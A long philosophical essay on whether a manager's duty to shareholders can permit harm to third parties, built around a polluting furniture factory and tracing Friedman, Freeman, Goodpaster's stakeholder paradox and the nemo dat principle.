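# The stakeholder paradox and the nemo dat principle: can a duty to shareholders permit managers to wrong others?

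## Managers, shareholders and the people a company affects

Business ethics is the part of applied ethics that deals with companies and the people who run them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Business Ethics*, most academics in the field consider its foundational question to be how, and in whose interests, managers should run a company. "Manager" here means anyone who makes decisions for a company on behalf of its owners, including directors as well as executives. The owners are the shareholders, who each hold part of the company's equity. When outsiders complain about what a company does to them, managers often reply that they have a duty to the shareholders to do it, and philosophers have argued for half a century over how far that reply justifies the company's conduct.

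Suppose a manager runs a furniture factory that sprays its chairs with lacquer, and the fumes drift over forty neighboring houses. The law sets no limit on the solvent in the lacquer. The company's own measurements, which nobody outside has seen, suggest that the fumes are giving some of the children there asthma. A filter would stop most of the fumes and would cost $300,000 a year. The families do not work at the factory or buy its chairs, which are all sold in other cities, so they cannot hurt its sales. The manager leaves the filter out of the budget. When a colleague asks why, she says she owes it to the shareholders.

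That would have been a good answer if the colleague had asked why she turned down a grander office for herself, but it is less clear that it justifies the fumes. The families are third parties, whom the company affects although they have agreed to nothing by contract or by investing. Suppose the manager owned the whole factory. Most people would say that she ought to fit the filter, or at least that saving $300,000 is a poor reason for making children ill. Does it matter that the $300,000 belongs to somebody else?

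### Owners who do not run the company

The owner of a corner shop usually runs it, but in a large company thousands of shareholders put up money, vote for a board of directors, and leave the rest to the board and its executives. Lawyers and economists call this the separation of ownership and control. Nelson (2023) describes a further separation, since institutions such as pension funds now stand between ordinary investors and the shares. A teacher whose pension fund holds shares in the furniture company may not know that she has a stake in it, let alone what it puts on its chairs. Nelson reports the conventional view that these separations benefit the economy on balance but have significant ethical drawbacks. The factory suggests how one could arise, since only the manager knows that the filter is missing, and she says she is acting for the people who gain from its absence.

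The relation between shareholders and managers is usually described as one of principal and agent. An agent acts on a principal's behalf, as a letting agent does for a landlord. Agents have interests of their own and generally know more about the job than their principals do. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Shareholders vs. Stakeholders Debate*, the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued in 1976 that executives often fail to maximise profits unless shareholders spend time and money on incentives and monitoring. Someone with two hundred shares in the furniture company has little chance of finding out how the manager spends her day, and would gain too little to make trying worthwhile.

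Partly for that reason, the law makes managers fiduciaries, as it does trustees. Fiduciaries owe loyalty and care to someone whose affairs they look after. The legal scholar Deborah DeMott, whom Laby cites, regards loyalty as what distinguishes fiduciary relationships. For a company director, care means getting the necessary information before deciding, and loyalty means behaving properly when her own interests conflict with the company's. Merton, in *Fiduciary Duty and Social Responsibility*, describes the arrangement as protection for shareholders against decisions that are grossly incompetent or tainted by a conflict of interest.

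The usual argument for protecting shareholders in particular starts from the order in which a company pays people. Suppose the furniture company takes in $10 million a year and has promised $9 million of it to employees, suppliers, lenders and the tax office. The shareholders get the remaining million, and in a year when takings fall to $9 million they get nothing. So whatever a lazy or dishonest manager wastes comes out of their part first, although limited liability means they can lose no more than they put in. Employees and lenders can have their wages and interest fixed by contract, but shareholders have a claim only on what is left over, which depends on how well the manager does her work.

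The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Marcoux (2003) with an argument of this kind, based on the vulnerability of those who bear the leftover risk, and lists several rivals. Boatright (1994) appeals to the good consequences of having managers favour shareholders, and Sollars (2002) to the promise in the contract between them. A manager who relies on vulnerability has a good reason not to cheat or neglect the shareholders, but the children across the fence are at least as exposed to her decisions, and they have no vote for the board. The appeal to consequences could in principle justify the fumes, but its defender would have to show that people do better overall when managers attend only to shareholders, even where the law has left a gap.

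Investors can sometimes waive these duties, or at least try to. When the investment firm Blackstone sold interests in its partnership to the public, it disclosed that the general partner would owe no duty, "fiduciary or otherwise", when exercising its discretion. Laby treats whether such waivers are binding as an open question for the courts. But investors can sensibly attempt one, because the duty exists for their benefit. Nobody would think that they could waive a duty the manager owed to the families.

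### Friedman's case for the shareholders

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of the manager's reply in *A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman 1970), an essay for the New York Times Magazine. He argued that executives should not pursue social aims at their employers' expense. The essay ran under the headline "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits", a phrase that, as Elrick and Thies point out, appears exactly once in his writings. Friedman had already made the argument in 1962, but the 1970 essay became the standard text for shareholder primacy, the view that managers are the shareholders' agents and should chiefly increase the value of their holdings.

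He begins by claiming that only people can have responsibilities. Philosophers disagree about this. Peter French has argued that a company's organisation chart and decision rules make it a moral agent in its own right, while Manuel Velasquez replied that those rules are just things people have designed in order to cooperate. The factory manager is a person on either view, so she faces her problem whichever is right.

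Friedman argues that executives work for the owners and should run the business as the owners wish, which usually means making as much money as possible. If the owners founded a hospital or a school, they may have a different goal, and the manager should then pursue that. An executive who spends company money on a social cause is spending the shareholders' money if profits fall, the customers' if prices rise and the employees' if wages drop. In effect she taxes them and decides how to spend the proceeds, though no voter chose her to do so. She may be good at making and selling chairs without knowing whether holding down their price will reduce inflation. Friedman does not object to a sole proprietor spending her own profits on social causes. Executives may also give away their own money, refuse to work for a particular company or resign, because they are then acting as principals.

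People who cite the essay often leave out the limits it sets. Friedman wrote that owners want to make money while keeping to the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". He ends with a narrower requirement that business stay within the rules of the game and engage in "open and free competition without deception or fraud". MIT Sloan Management Review adds that the theory does not require managers to chase short-term profit, and that it allows spending on charity and staff morale when this is the best use of the money.

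It is unclear whether these limits rule out the lacquer fumes. One of Friedman's examples of misguided responsibility is an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the company's interests or the law require, which describes fitting the filter exactly. But ethical custom may well forbid making the neighbours' children ill to save money, and if it does, a manager who fits the filter is only following Friedman's rules. The same MIT Sloan Management Review article reports a survey that asked 15,000 managers from various countries whether most of their fellow citizens thought profit was a company's only goal or thought companies were also responsible for the well-being of stakeholders. Only 40% of the American managers chose profit alone, the highest share of any country. These were guesses about other people's opinions of companies in general, so they are weak evidence on any particular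 pollutant, but they make it risky to assume that American custom requires nothing beyond the law.

The comparison with taxes also fits some of Friedman's examples better than others. Hiring unemployed people instead of better-qualified applicants to reduce poverty is a kind of gift, and it is fair to ask whose money pays for it. Refraining from harming the children's lungs is not obviously a gift to them. If the company had no right to save $300,000 by going without the filter, a manager who installs it takes nothing that the shareholders were entitled to keep.

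Friedman's partial answer is that markets work by voluntary agreement, and that a society has to fall back on politics where unanimous agreement is not feasible. On this view, people who want managers to act sooner have simply failed to persuade a majority. This is a serious point about a well-known pollutant, since a legislature has an authority to weigh jobs against health that no factory manager has. It is much weaker here, because the measurements are in the company's files and voters cannot act on a danger they have not heard of.

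### Freeman and the stakeholder approach

The main rival to Friedman's view goes back to R. Edward Freeman's 1984 book on strategic management. A stakeholder is anyone who affects or is affected by a company's decisions, such as employees, customers, neighbours and the shareholders themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Freeman holds that a company's purpose is to coordinate its stakeholders and serve them jointly. On this view, as described in MIT Sloan Management Review, a manager must ensure that the company violates no stakeholder's ethical rights, and must balance stakeholders' legitimate interests even when that lowers profit.

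The article gives an example in which the two theories lead to different conclusions. A company has made its products in a small Midwestern town for more than thirty years. It no longer sells them in the United States, so a backlash at home could hardly affect its sales, and its executives decide to move production abroad. Under shareholder theory, the executives should close the plant and give the town and the workers only what the law requires, because the company would never recover money spent on retraining. Under stakeholder theory, they may also be allowed to close it, but they should help retrain people and attract new industry.

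As in the plant closure, the people who suffer from the factory's fumes cannot retaliate. But the town asks for help after a loss, while the families want the company to stop injuring them. The first half of the stakeholder manager's job would cover the families' demand without any balancing. Someone who holds Friedman's view and takes "ethical custom" seriously might agree. So the two camps are probably closer on the fumes than on the closure, and a defence of the manager that works for the closure may fail for the fumes.

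The 1984 version of the theory would also do less for the families than it might seem. In a passage that the philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster quotes in *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis* (1991), Freeman wrote that in practice managers must be willing to ignore groups who will have little or no impact on the company at the time. Forty households that buy no chairs are such a group. A manager can draw up a careful list of stakeholders and still attend only to the ones who could cause trouble. Later stakeholder theorists mostly go further and count the interests of non-shareholders as ends in themselves. They then face the awkward questions, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia, of who counts, which of their interests count, and how a manager would know when she had struck a balance.

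The dispute reflects two views of what a company is like. Stakeholder theorists tend to compare it to a state, with stakeholders as citizens who deserve a voice. Defenders of the shareholders compare it to a set of contracts, whose parties can leave if they dislike the terms. The contract comparison fits an employee with other job offers fairly well, but it has no obvious place for the families next to the lacquer works, who never signed a contract and could leave only by selling their houses.

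### Duty, permission and excuse

When the manager says that she owes it to the shareholders to leave out the filter, she might mean that she has a duty to do so, that she is permitted to do so, or that people should not blame her for it. Each of these claims needs a different argument.

A person has a duty to do something when it would be wrong not to do it, but philosophers use the word in a weaker and a stronger sense. W. D. Ross called a duty *prima facie* if it counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed. If I have promised to meet a friend for lunch and come across a road accident where I can help, the promise still counts in favour of going to lunch, but I should stop and help. My duty all things considered is what I ought to do when everything is taken into account. If leaving out the filter were the manager's duty in this second sense, she would be permitted to do it, because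 an act cannot be both what she ought to do and wrong. But the duty she can readily point to, looking after the shareholders' money, is only prima facie, and whether it permits her to leave out the filter depends on how it weighs against the asthma.

A duty can also fail to cover an act at all. Friedman's manager has a duty to make money, but it never extended to fraud, so she does not weigh the profits of fraud against its wrongness. Perhaps the duty to shareholders covers releasing the fumes but is outweighed by the children's claims, or perhaps it does not cover releasing them. The manager should fit the filter either way. The difference matters when the sums get larger, since a duty that is only outweighed at $300,000 might prevail at $300 million.

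The law does not mention the solvent, so the manager has a legal permission to leave out the filter. Her critics are asking whether she also has a moral permission, which would mean that leaving it out is not wrong. Some moral permissions come from consent. A surgeon, for example, may cut a patient who has agreed to the operation. Similarly, the shareholders can release the manager from what she owes them, so if they all vote for the filter, she may buy it with their money. But to defend leaving it out, she needs a different permission, to expose the families to the fumes, and the families have not agreed to that.

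Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but disputes the blame. The manager would have a good excuse if head office had hidden the measurements from her. The threat of dismissal, which Friedman thought was real for executives who spend shareholders' money on good causes, might be a partial excuse, depending on how badly she needed the job. Either way, the families would still have a complaint against somebody, and very likely a claim to compensation. Excuses are also little help to a manager who is still deciding, because she cannot justify choosing to do wrong by expecting people to blame her less afterwards.

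The philosopher Goodpaster argued in his 1991 paper that managers face a paradox. If they consider other people only so far as those people help or hinder the company, ethics seems to have no place in business, but if they owe everyone the loyalty due to shareholders, ethics seems to leave no room for business. His solution was the *nemo dat* principle, Latin for "no one gives what he does not have", which holds that shareholders cannot give a manager a moral permission they lack themselves. If he is right, a manager who cites her duty to shareholders may still be describing a duty, and sometimes an excuse, but the question remains whether that duty can ever permit her to do what would otherwise wrong the company's neighbors.

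## How the stakeholder paradox arises

In *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis*, Goodpaster starts from the way managers make decisions, which he divides into six steps. He had published the steps two years earlier under the acronym PASCAL. The factory manager goes through all six when she prepares her budget. She collects the facts, such as the price of the filter and the measurements of the fumes (perception), and works out how each option would affect people (analysis). Then she decides how much each effect should count (synthesis), settles on an option (choice), carries it out (action) and, if it turns out badly, decides differently next time (learning).

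Goodpaster uses "stakeholder analysis" to mean finding out whom a decision affects and how, and "stakeholder synthesis" to mean deciding what those people's interests count for. Many writers at the time recommended stakeholder analysis as a way of bringing ethical values into management, but Goodpaster thought they expected too much of it.

### Listing people and weighing them

Suppose the manager finds that if she buys the filter, the shareholders will get $700,000 next year instead of $1 million, the children will breathe much cleaner air, and little will change for the employees, customers and lenders. These findings alone don't determine whether she should buy it. A manager who cares about the children will see a reason to buy the filter and one who cares only about the dividend will see a reason not to, even if they agree about all the effects. A burglar also does a careful stakeholder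 analysis when he finds out which neighbours are at home, whether the owner keeps a dog and how long the police take to arrive, but he does it because they might interfere.

Goodpaster grants that making the list can change the person who makes it, because she has to imagine what the decision will be like for other people and may begin to feel for them. But he calls this connection contingent, and it fails in the burglar's case. Goodpaster also thinks a manager's list can reveal something about her. If she includes families who can do nothing to the company, perhaps she cares about how she affects them as well as how they might affect her. This is evidence about her character, not an argument for the filter. Even as evidence it is not very reliable, since a cautious manager might list the families in case one of them finds a way to sue.

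Almost any decision affects a great many people slightly, so a manager's list of those effects may not be neutral. If she writes down the asthma but leaves out the smell of lacquer on the washing, she has already judged that the asthma matters more. She brought that judgement to the list, so to find out whether it is correct, we still have to ask what people's interests should count for.

Goodpaster, Maines and Rovang (2002), in *Stakeholder Thinking*, complained that neither supporters nor opponents of stakeholder thinking used the phrase clearly or consistently. They too separated analysis from synthesis. According to *Stakeholder theory*, an essay on what Catholic social thought could add to the subject, they argued that the stakeholder idea is effective for analyzing a decision but weak for reaching one. The essay also quotes Lorenzo Sacconi, who wrote in 2006 that the term gives no criterion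 for balancing conflicting claims.

So the manager has to add a moral principle from somewhere else. If she is a utilitarian, she will compare the illness the filter would prevent with the good the shareholders would get from $300,000. If she believes in a social contract, she will ask whether the families would have agreed to rules that let a factory do this to them without telling them. She could also add the principle that only the shareholders count, and her list of stakeholders would be just as useful.

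### Other people as means and obstacles

Goodpaster describes the two kinds of synthesis he considers most natural. A manager who takes the strategic approach aims to benefit the company and its shareholders, and gives weight to other people only so far as they help or hinder her. In MIT Sloan Management Review's terms, she views them as means to profit and not as ends.

She will often do the same things as a manager with a conscience. She pays the lacquer sprayers enough to keep them, and if a chair is prone to collapse, she recalls it before customers sue. She may even buy the filter. Suppose the families would sue if they learned of the measurements, and the case would cost the company $2 million. The filter costs $300,000, so she should buy it if the chance that they find out this year is above 15%. The children therefore get clean air if the chance is 20% (an expected cost of $400,000)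 but not if it is 5% (an expected cost of $100,000), even though they are equally ill in both cases.

The calculation also gives her a reason to lower the chance of discovery. If she could cut it from 20% to 5% by spending $10,000 on keeping the measurements secret, secrecy would cost the company $110,000 on average, much less than a filter. A manager who thinks this way may be pleasant and may never notice that she has left anything out, but the children's illness has affected her decision only by making a lawsuit more expensive. Goodpaster has this kind of result in mind when he writes that the strategic approach appears to yield "business without ethics".

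Looking further ahead does not solve the problem. *Stakeholder theory* criticises the business case for social responsibility, whose more enlightened defenders let a company give up some profit now for a good reputation and better returns later. On that view, looking after stakeholders still has to be profitable. A manager with a long horizon will take the lawsuit more seriously, because the families have more years in which to find out. But if she is confident that they never will, her longer horizon does not protect them.

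A defender of the shareholders might reply that the manager may have moral reasons for adopting the strategic approach, such as keeping a promise to the people who invested or following a rule that makes everyone better off overall. But once she has adopted it, she does not ask whether she is wronging the families. The label "strategic" also fits fewer people than it might seem. Friedman forbids fraud even when it would be profitable, so his manager is not purely strategic. And Goodpaster notes that Kenneth Andrews, who wrote about corporate strategy, used the word in a broader and more social sense. A manager who counted the children's health among her company's aims might be strategic in Andrews's sense but not in Goodpaster's.

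The philosopher John Ladd argued that people who act for organisations have to reason in roughly this way. In his 1970 essay "Morality and the Ideal of Rationality in Formal Organizations", which Goodpaster quotes, he held that a decision is rational for an organisation if it serves the organisation's objectives, and that the interests of individuals matter only as "limiting operating conditions". The manager would then treat the neighbours' lungs as a practical constraint, much like the height of the drying room's ceiling. Ladd compared organisations to machines and concluded that it is a logical mistake to expect them to follow moral principles. In his view, an official who decides by her scruples instead of the organisation's objectives breaks the basic rules of her role.

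Goodpaster (2022), in *Times of Insight*, replies that Ladd mistook an observation for a necessity. Managers may in fact leave moral principles out of a company's objectives, but Goodpaster regards that as a failure of the institution, which its managers could correct. Ladd's argument is also hard to apply to the manager herself. Even if a factory can no more have obligations than a lathe can, it was the manager who struck the filter from the budget, and she did not become a machine by taking the job. Perhaps Ladd has described the rules of her activity correctly, but they do not settle what she ought to do. A chess player who leaves the board to put out a fire may lose on time, but that does not mean she ought to have stayed.

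### The same loyalty for everyone

A manager who finds the strategic approach repellent might instead take the multi-fiduciary approach, on which she owes the families, employees, customers and other stakeholders the same kind of loyalty she owes the shareholders. Goodpaster has since explained that "multi-fiduciary" was his label for Freeman's view that the fiduciary duty to shareholders should extend to all stakeholders. The children's asthma now counts for its own sake, however unlikely the families are to discover its cause, so she buys the filter and has no reason to spend $10,000 on secrecy.

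This looks like a clear improvement until the manager has to decide what to do with the $700,000 left once the filter is running. A fiduciary has to do more than avoid injuring people. A trustee who looks after orphans' money, for example, must invest it and advance their interests, as well as not steal it. If the manager owes the families that kind of loyalty, they have a claim on the $700,000 too. The families would like a playground, the employees higher wages, and the customers cheaper chairs. The shareholders, whose only claim is on what is left over, now have to compete for that too.

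Goodpaster thinks the multi-fiduciary approach breaks faith with the people who supplied the capital, because they bought their shares on the understanding that the manager would use the money for their benefit. A manager who treats them as one group of claimants among many is spending their money on a different basis from the one on which they supplied it. The law of the time reflected the same understanding. As Goodpaster described it in 1991, courts gave managers broad latitude but expected them to reason from the company's long-term economic interest, and limited charitable gifts in the same way, to keep managers accountable to investors. But the accusation depends on what the investors had reason to expect. If a company had told everyone who bought its shares that the neighbours would get a playground, its manager would not betray them by building one.

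Marcoux, whose argument Goodpaster discusses approvingly, thinks the approach is confused as well as unfair. Being someone's fiduciary means being partial to that person's interests. A lawyer who treated both sides of a lawsuit with perfect fairness would be doing the judge's job, and neither side would have a lawyer. Marcoux concludes that managers who must be impartial among stakeholders with competing interests are "fiduciaries to no one".

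Even a manager willing to act as a judge would have no law to apply. William Evan and Freeman themselves wrote that she would need abilities like King Solomon's. *Stakeholder theory* predicts that she would be unable to decide, and that the most powerful groups would then almost inevitably get their way. The essay offers no evidence from actual companies, but it is easy to see how this could happen. The employees can strike and the lenders can refuse a loan. The families next to the factory can do neither, so a manager might sincerely profess loyalty to them yet give them only about as much as a strategic manager would.

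Goodpaster also objects that the multi-fiduciary approach would turn a private company into a public institution. If the manager divides the company's money among neighbours, workers, customers and investors according to her view of their needs, she is doing what a town council does with taxes. The neighbours could reasonably ask for a vote, and so could everyone else. If they all had one, the company would be run like a small government, so the multi-fiduciary approach appears to yield "ethics without business".

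Friedman had much the same worry when he compared socially minded executives to unelected tax collectors. In his 2022 book, Goodpaster says that Friedman's warning once struck him as a bit excessive but seems almost prophetic now that executives use corporate resources for partisan causes. A company that campaigns for one side in an election does seem to be using power that nobody gave it, but a company that fits a filter is not campaigning.

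### Four claims that cannot all be true

Goodpaster's conclusion, which he calls the stakeholder paradox, is that it seems both essential and illegitimate for managers to go beyond the strategic approach to the multi-fiduciary one. We can turn this into four claims:

1. It is wrong for managers to take the strategic approach, because they would be treating other people only as means or obstacles.
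2. It is wrong for managers to take the multi-fiduciary approach, because they would be breaking faith with the shareholders.
3. Managers have to take one of these approaches.
4. Managers can run a company without doing wrong.

Any three of these claims could be true together, but not all four. If both approaches are wrong and managers have no alternative, every manager does wrong simply by doing her job.

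There are accordingly four ways out. Ladd's followers can deny that there is anything wrong with the strategic approach, at least for someone acting on an organisation's behalf. Defenders of the multi-fiduciary approach can say that shareholders have no special claim for a manager to betray. A pessimist can accept that nobody runs a company innocently, although he will then owe some advice to everyone with a pension. Goodpaster ends his abstract by calling for a third approach to stakeholder thinking, so he denies that managers have only the two. (Boatright and Freeman both later denied that the paradox was real.)

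If the manager simply had one duty to the shareholders and another to the families, her situation would be no more paradoxical than that of the person who passes a road accident on the way to lunch. It looks worse because of the implausible assumption that she cannot give the families' interests any weight in their own right without becoming their fiduciary.

### Duties without fiduciary loyalty

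The strategic manager thinks that the families' health does not matter in itself and that she has no duty to advance their interests. The multi-fiduciary manager rejects both beliefs. But a manager could reject only the first. She could think that the children's health matters in itself, and that she may not damage it, without thinking it is her job to look after them.

Most of us treat strangers this way. A driver must not run over a pedestrian, but he need not manage the pedestrian's savings. A lawyer works for her client against the other side, but she still may not forge evidence, and refusing to forge it does not make the other side her client.

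Managers can likewise owe people non-fiduciary duties, such as duties not to injure them, not to deceive them and to keep agreements with them. Some of these duties are easy to owe to everybody at once. The manager can avoid deceiving the families, the employees and the shareholders without choosing among them, whereas she has to choose how to spend $300,000. The duty not to injure people is more complicated. If she could pay for the filter only by dismissing three sprayers, they would be worse off, and on a broad enough definition of harm she would harm somebody whatever she did. But a sprayer who loses a job that nobody promised him for life does not have the same complaint as a child with damaged lungs. Anyone who relies on a duty not to harm people therefore has to say which harms wrong them.

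This approach gives a sensible answer in the fumes case. The manager must fit the filter, and she can then refuse to build the playground without wronging anybody. If a parent asks her whether the air is safe, she must not say yes. It is less clear that she had to volunteer the measurements before anyone asked, because silence is not always deceit, but keeping quiet while the children breathed the fumes would be hard to justify. The shareholders get their $700,000, and they are still the only people whose interests she has to promote with the company's money.

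The answer is less complete for the factory that moves abroad after thirty years in the same small town. If the executives give fair notice and keep their contracts, they may not have injured or deceived anyone, and the duties listed so far do not require them to retrain the workers. A stakeholder theorist will think something is missing, and could add a duty of gratitude to people who have worked for the company for most of their lives. That would not be a fiduciary duty either. So someone can agree with Goodpaster that there is a third approach but disagree about how much it requires.

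In his later work, Goodpaster explicitly distinguishes "fiduciary obligations and non-fiduciary obligations" between companies and their stakeholders. In a 2017 article that he reprints in the book, he argues that the fiduciary duty to shareholders is provisional because obligations to employees, customers, suppliers, local communities and the environment limit it. He calls this the Shareholder Proviso. He adds a Stakeholder Proviso, which is that responsibilities to stakeholders are also provisional, and a manager who satisfies her stakeholders has not necessarily acted well. If most of the forty families asked the company not to hire people of a certain religion, it would be wrong for the manager to agree, even though it would please them. The multi-fiduciary manager therefore has a further problem, because she can be loyal to everyone without asking whether what they want is worth serving.

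Goodpaster now holds that the duty to investors, who are exposed to managers they cannot supervise, rests on respect for human dignity, and that the obligations to everyone else rest on concern for the common good. Few people would object to either ideal, but both are too general to help a manager much in deciding, for example, how many dollars to spend to prevent a case of asthma.

Joseph Heath fills the gap differently. As Goodpaster describes his view, managers need no fiduciary duties beyond the one to shareholders, but they should accept moral constraints that come from market failures. Economists would call the lacquer fumes an externality, a cost that falls on people who are not parties to the sale. Heath's manager would refuse to profit from it, and she wouldn't need to find out what else the families want. Heath is a critic of stakeholder theory, so one can reject the choice between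 the strategic and multi-fiduciary approaches without accepting that theory.

The manager could concede that she has a non-fiduciary duty not to injure the children and still give her original answer. She might say that she would have to fit the filter if she owned the factory, but that she is acting for other people. Acting for others does sometimes change what a person may do. A bailiff may take a debtor's furniture on behalf of a court, although he would be a thief if he took it for himself. Goodpaster therefore needs a reason to think that shareholders do not give a manager similar permission, and he offers the nemo dat principle.

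## The nemo dat principle, step by step

The principle takes its name from a rule about ownership. If a thief steals a bicycle and sells it to a student, the student does not own it, however much she paid, because the thief did not own it. If she then sells it to her flatmate, the flatmate does not own it either, and the original owner can still demand it back. Lawyers call this rule *nemo dat quod non habet* ("no one gives what they do not have"). Goodpaster's idea is that moral permissions work the same way, so no one can pass on a permission they do not have.

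### Innocent buyers

The property rule has exceptions, in which a buyer gets rights the seller did not have. If these exceptions have a moral counterpart, shareholders might be able to give a manager a permission they do not have themselves.

One of them concerns voidable title. Suppose a con man buys a bicycle with a cheque that bounces. The seller meant him to have it, so he becomes its owner, but she can cancel the sale when she discovers the fraud. If he sells it before then to someone who pays a fair price and doesn't suspect the fraud, that buyer generally keeps it, even though the con man could have lost it, and the original seller can pursue only the con man.

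Another exception concerns apparent authority. The owner of a bicycle shop puts an assistant behind the counter but privately forbids him to sell the racing bicycles. If the assistant sells one anyway, the customer can usually keep it, because the owner made it look as though the assistant had permission to sell it.

In both cases an innocent person must bear a loss. The law puts that loss on the person who trusted the con man or created the misleading appearance, and protects a buyer who had no reason to be suspicious. A buyer who knew about the bounced cheque would have to give the bicycle back. The factory manager has read the measurements of the fumes, so she is like the buyer who knew about the cheque.

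A manager whom head office had deceived about the measurements would be more like the innocent buyer, but even she would get less protection. The buyer can keep riding the bicycle after he learns about the fraud because it is now his, but the manager's initial good faith would not entitle her to keep releasing the fumes once she learned about the asthma. Her ignorance would excuse only what she had done before then.

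Apparent authority has a closer counterpart in ethics, but it does not help the manager either. Suppose the forty families let a residents' committee negotiate for them, and the committee accepts $5,000 a household to put up with the smell of lacquer. A family who had privately told the committee to refuse would have a weaker complaint against the manager, who reasonably thought they had agreed. Their complaint is weaker because the people who lose by the misleading appearance helped create it. Shareholders cannot create it on the families' behalf. If they assure the manager that the fumes are acceptable, that does not weaken the families' complaint, just as the thief's assurance that the bicycle is his does not weaken the owner's claim to it.

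### What Goodpaster claims

In *Weeding Out Flawed Versions of Shareholder Primacy*, Mejia (2019) quotes the passage from Goodpaster's 1991 paper that comes closest to the Latin maxim. Goodpaster writes that nobody can expect an agent to behave in a way that is "ethically less responsible than what he would expect of himself". He infers that a company's conscience is "a logical and moral extension of the consciences of its principals".

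Goodpaster typically reasons from the individual to the company. He describes this as the reverse of the method in Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates proposes to look for justice first in a city because it will be easier to see there than in a single soul. Goodpaster asks what we expect of a responsible person and then applies the answer to organisations, which he calls the Principle of Moral Projection. In the case of the fumes, this means first asking what one person who owned the factory could rightly do to the neighbours.

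Taken literally, though, the quoted sentence sets the standard by what the principal would expect of himself, and some principals expect very little. A gangster who sends an employee to burn down a restaurant would gladly have done it himself. The standard therefore has to come from someone other than the principal. The same passage mentions the obligations that shareholders "would be expected to honor", and a note in *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis* suggests that the community does the expecting. In that note, Goodpaster proposes that the principle could also cover clients and professionals in law, medicine, education, government and religion, where ethical standards normally embody the community's expectations. The gangster fails this test because the community does not expect people to tolerate arson from him or anyone he sends.

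The claim that managers inherit only the shareholders' permissions is a reconstruction of Goodpaster's view, not his own wording. He writes about what principals can expect of their agents, whereas the reconstruction is about what agents may do. The two are closely connected. If the shareholders cannot properly expect the manager to release the fumes, she cannot justify releasing them by saying that the shareholders expect it. But she might have some other justification, so it does not follow from this alone that she acts wrongly. The reconstruction preserves the distinction between lacking the shareholders' permission and acting wrongly. It is also closer to the property rule, because one person can give another a permission, just as they can give a bicycle.

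The reason to accept the principle is that if acting for somebody else could create a new permission to harm third parties, people could escape their duties by hiring each other. Two factory owners, neither of whom may poison the neighbours, could each run the other's factory and release the fumes on the other's behalf, and neither would do anything wrong. The neighbours would breathe the same air as before, and the only difference would be two contracts they had not signed. Requiring the contracts to be sincere would not solve the problem, because the fumes would be just as harmful.

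A bailiff may take a debtor's furniture for a creditor who may not take it himself. This is consistent with the nemo dat principle because the bailiff's permission comes from a court order, and the court has authority over the debtor that the creditor lacks. If the creditor had sent his brother to collect the sofa without a court order, the brother would have been stealing it.

### A limit on permissions or a transfer of duties

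We can state the principle more exactly with two sets. Let *S* contain everything the shareholders could permissibly do if they ran the business themselves and knew what the manager knows. Let *G* contain everything that becomes permissible for the manager because the shareholders have authorised it. The permission reading of the principle is then:

*G* ⊆ *S*

In words, the shareholders' authority can make an act permissible for the manager only if the shareholders could permissibly do it themselves. If releasing the fumes is not in *S*, it is not in *G*, so a manager whose only ground is the shareholders' authority may not release them. Buying office chairs with the company's money is in both sets. The manager could not spend other people's money without their authority, but the shareholders may spend it on chairs and can let her do so for them.

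The condition about knowledge is there because most shareholders in the furniture company have never heard of the measurements. Their ignorance excuses them from blame for the asthma, but a manager who knows about the asthma does not have that excuse. Mejia includes a similar condition when he says that a manager should ask what moral shareholders would do if they ran the business with her information and expertise.

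*G* can also be much smaller than *S*. The shareholders could close a profitable factory and turn it into a ballroom, but the manager may not do this without their agreement. The principle limits what shareholders can authorise, and they decide how much of that to authorise.

Mejia accepts this limit. An agent's fiduciary duties, he writes, do not "license behavior by the agent that would be prohibited to the principal". But he thinks that Goodpaster goes further and makes managers take over all the shareholders' moral obligations. That is the duty reading. If *D*ₛ is the set of the shareholders' obligations and *D*ₘ the set of the manager's, it says:

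*D*ₛ ⊆ *D*ₘ

The duty reading implies the permission reading. If the shareholders have a duty not to poison the neighbours, and the manager takes over all their duties, then she has that duty too, and acting on their authority cannot release her from it. The permission reading does not imply the duty reading. If each shareholder ought to give to charity, the duty reading requires the manager to give on their behalf, while the permission reading allows her to pay them their dividends and leave the giving to them.

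The two readings differ even if the shareholders ought to give to charity. Someone might object that giving nothing is then something the shareholders may not do, so it lies outside *S*, and the manager may not give nothing either. But the permission reading limits only what she does on their authority, and she does not need their authority to refrain from giving their money away. A stranger who found their money in the street would not need their permission to refrain from donating it either.

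The duty reading also has strange results if we apply it without restrictions. A retired bus driver who owns shares in a hospital company has a duty not to perform heart surgery. The surgeon who manages the hospital does not take on this duty because the driver owns shares. No doubt a defender could find a restriction that exempts the surgeon, and Mejia proposes to sort shareholders' duties into those that pass to managers and those that need not. The weaker permission reading is enough for the case of the lacquer fumes.

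### A furnace with one owner or a million

Suppose a man owns a furnace on the edge of a town. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will explode and kill 10,000 neighbours, so the expected number of deaths is 10 a year. He makes $50 million a year from it, and would make $20 million a year less from a safe furnace. The neighbours do not know about the danger and get nothing from the furnace.

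Suppose we agree that he may not keep running the furnace. (Anyone who disagrees can raise the chance of an explosion until it seems too high.) He has probably never hurt anybody, since even over forty years the chance that the furnace does not explode is 0.999 to the power of 40, or about 96%. But putting people in serious danger without their knowledge can wrong them even if nobody is hurt.

The owner now hires a manager to run the furnace, which still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the same 10,000 people. He can give her the keys, a salary and the use of his property, because these are his to give, but he cannot give her permission to endanger the neighbours, because he never had it. If she could run the furnace without doing wrong, he could have made running it permissible just by paying someone else to do it.

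The law takes a similar attitude to the owner who hires the manager. Dalley explains in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law lets people act through agents without letting them escape liability or the other consequences of their choices. Her point is about the principal, while Goodpaster's is about the agent. If both are right, neither the owner nor the manager can avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

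The owner then sells the company to a million people, who buy one share each. The manager stays, and the expected number of deaths is still 10 a year. But each shareholder's portion is only 10 ÷ 1,000,000 deaths a year, or one death every 100,000 years. This looks like the sort of risk that people may impose on strangers. We let people drive carefully to the cinema, for example, even though this puts pedestrians at some risk. Perhaps each shareholder has a permission to impose a tiny risk, and the manager has received all million permissions.

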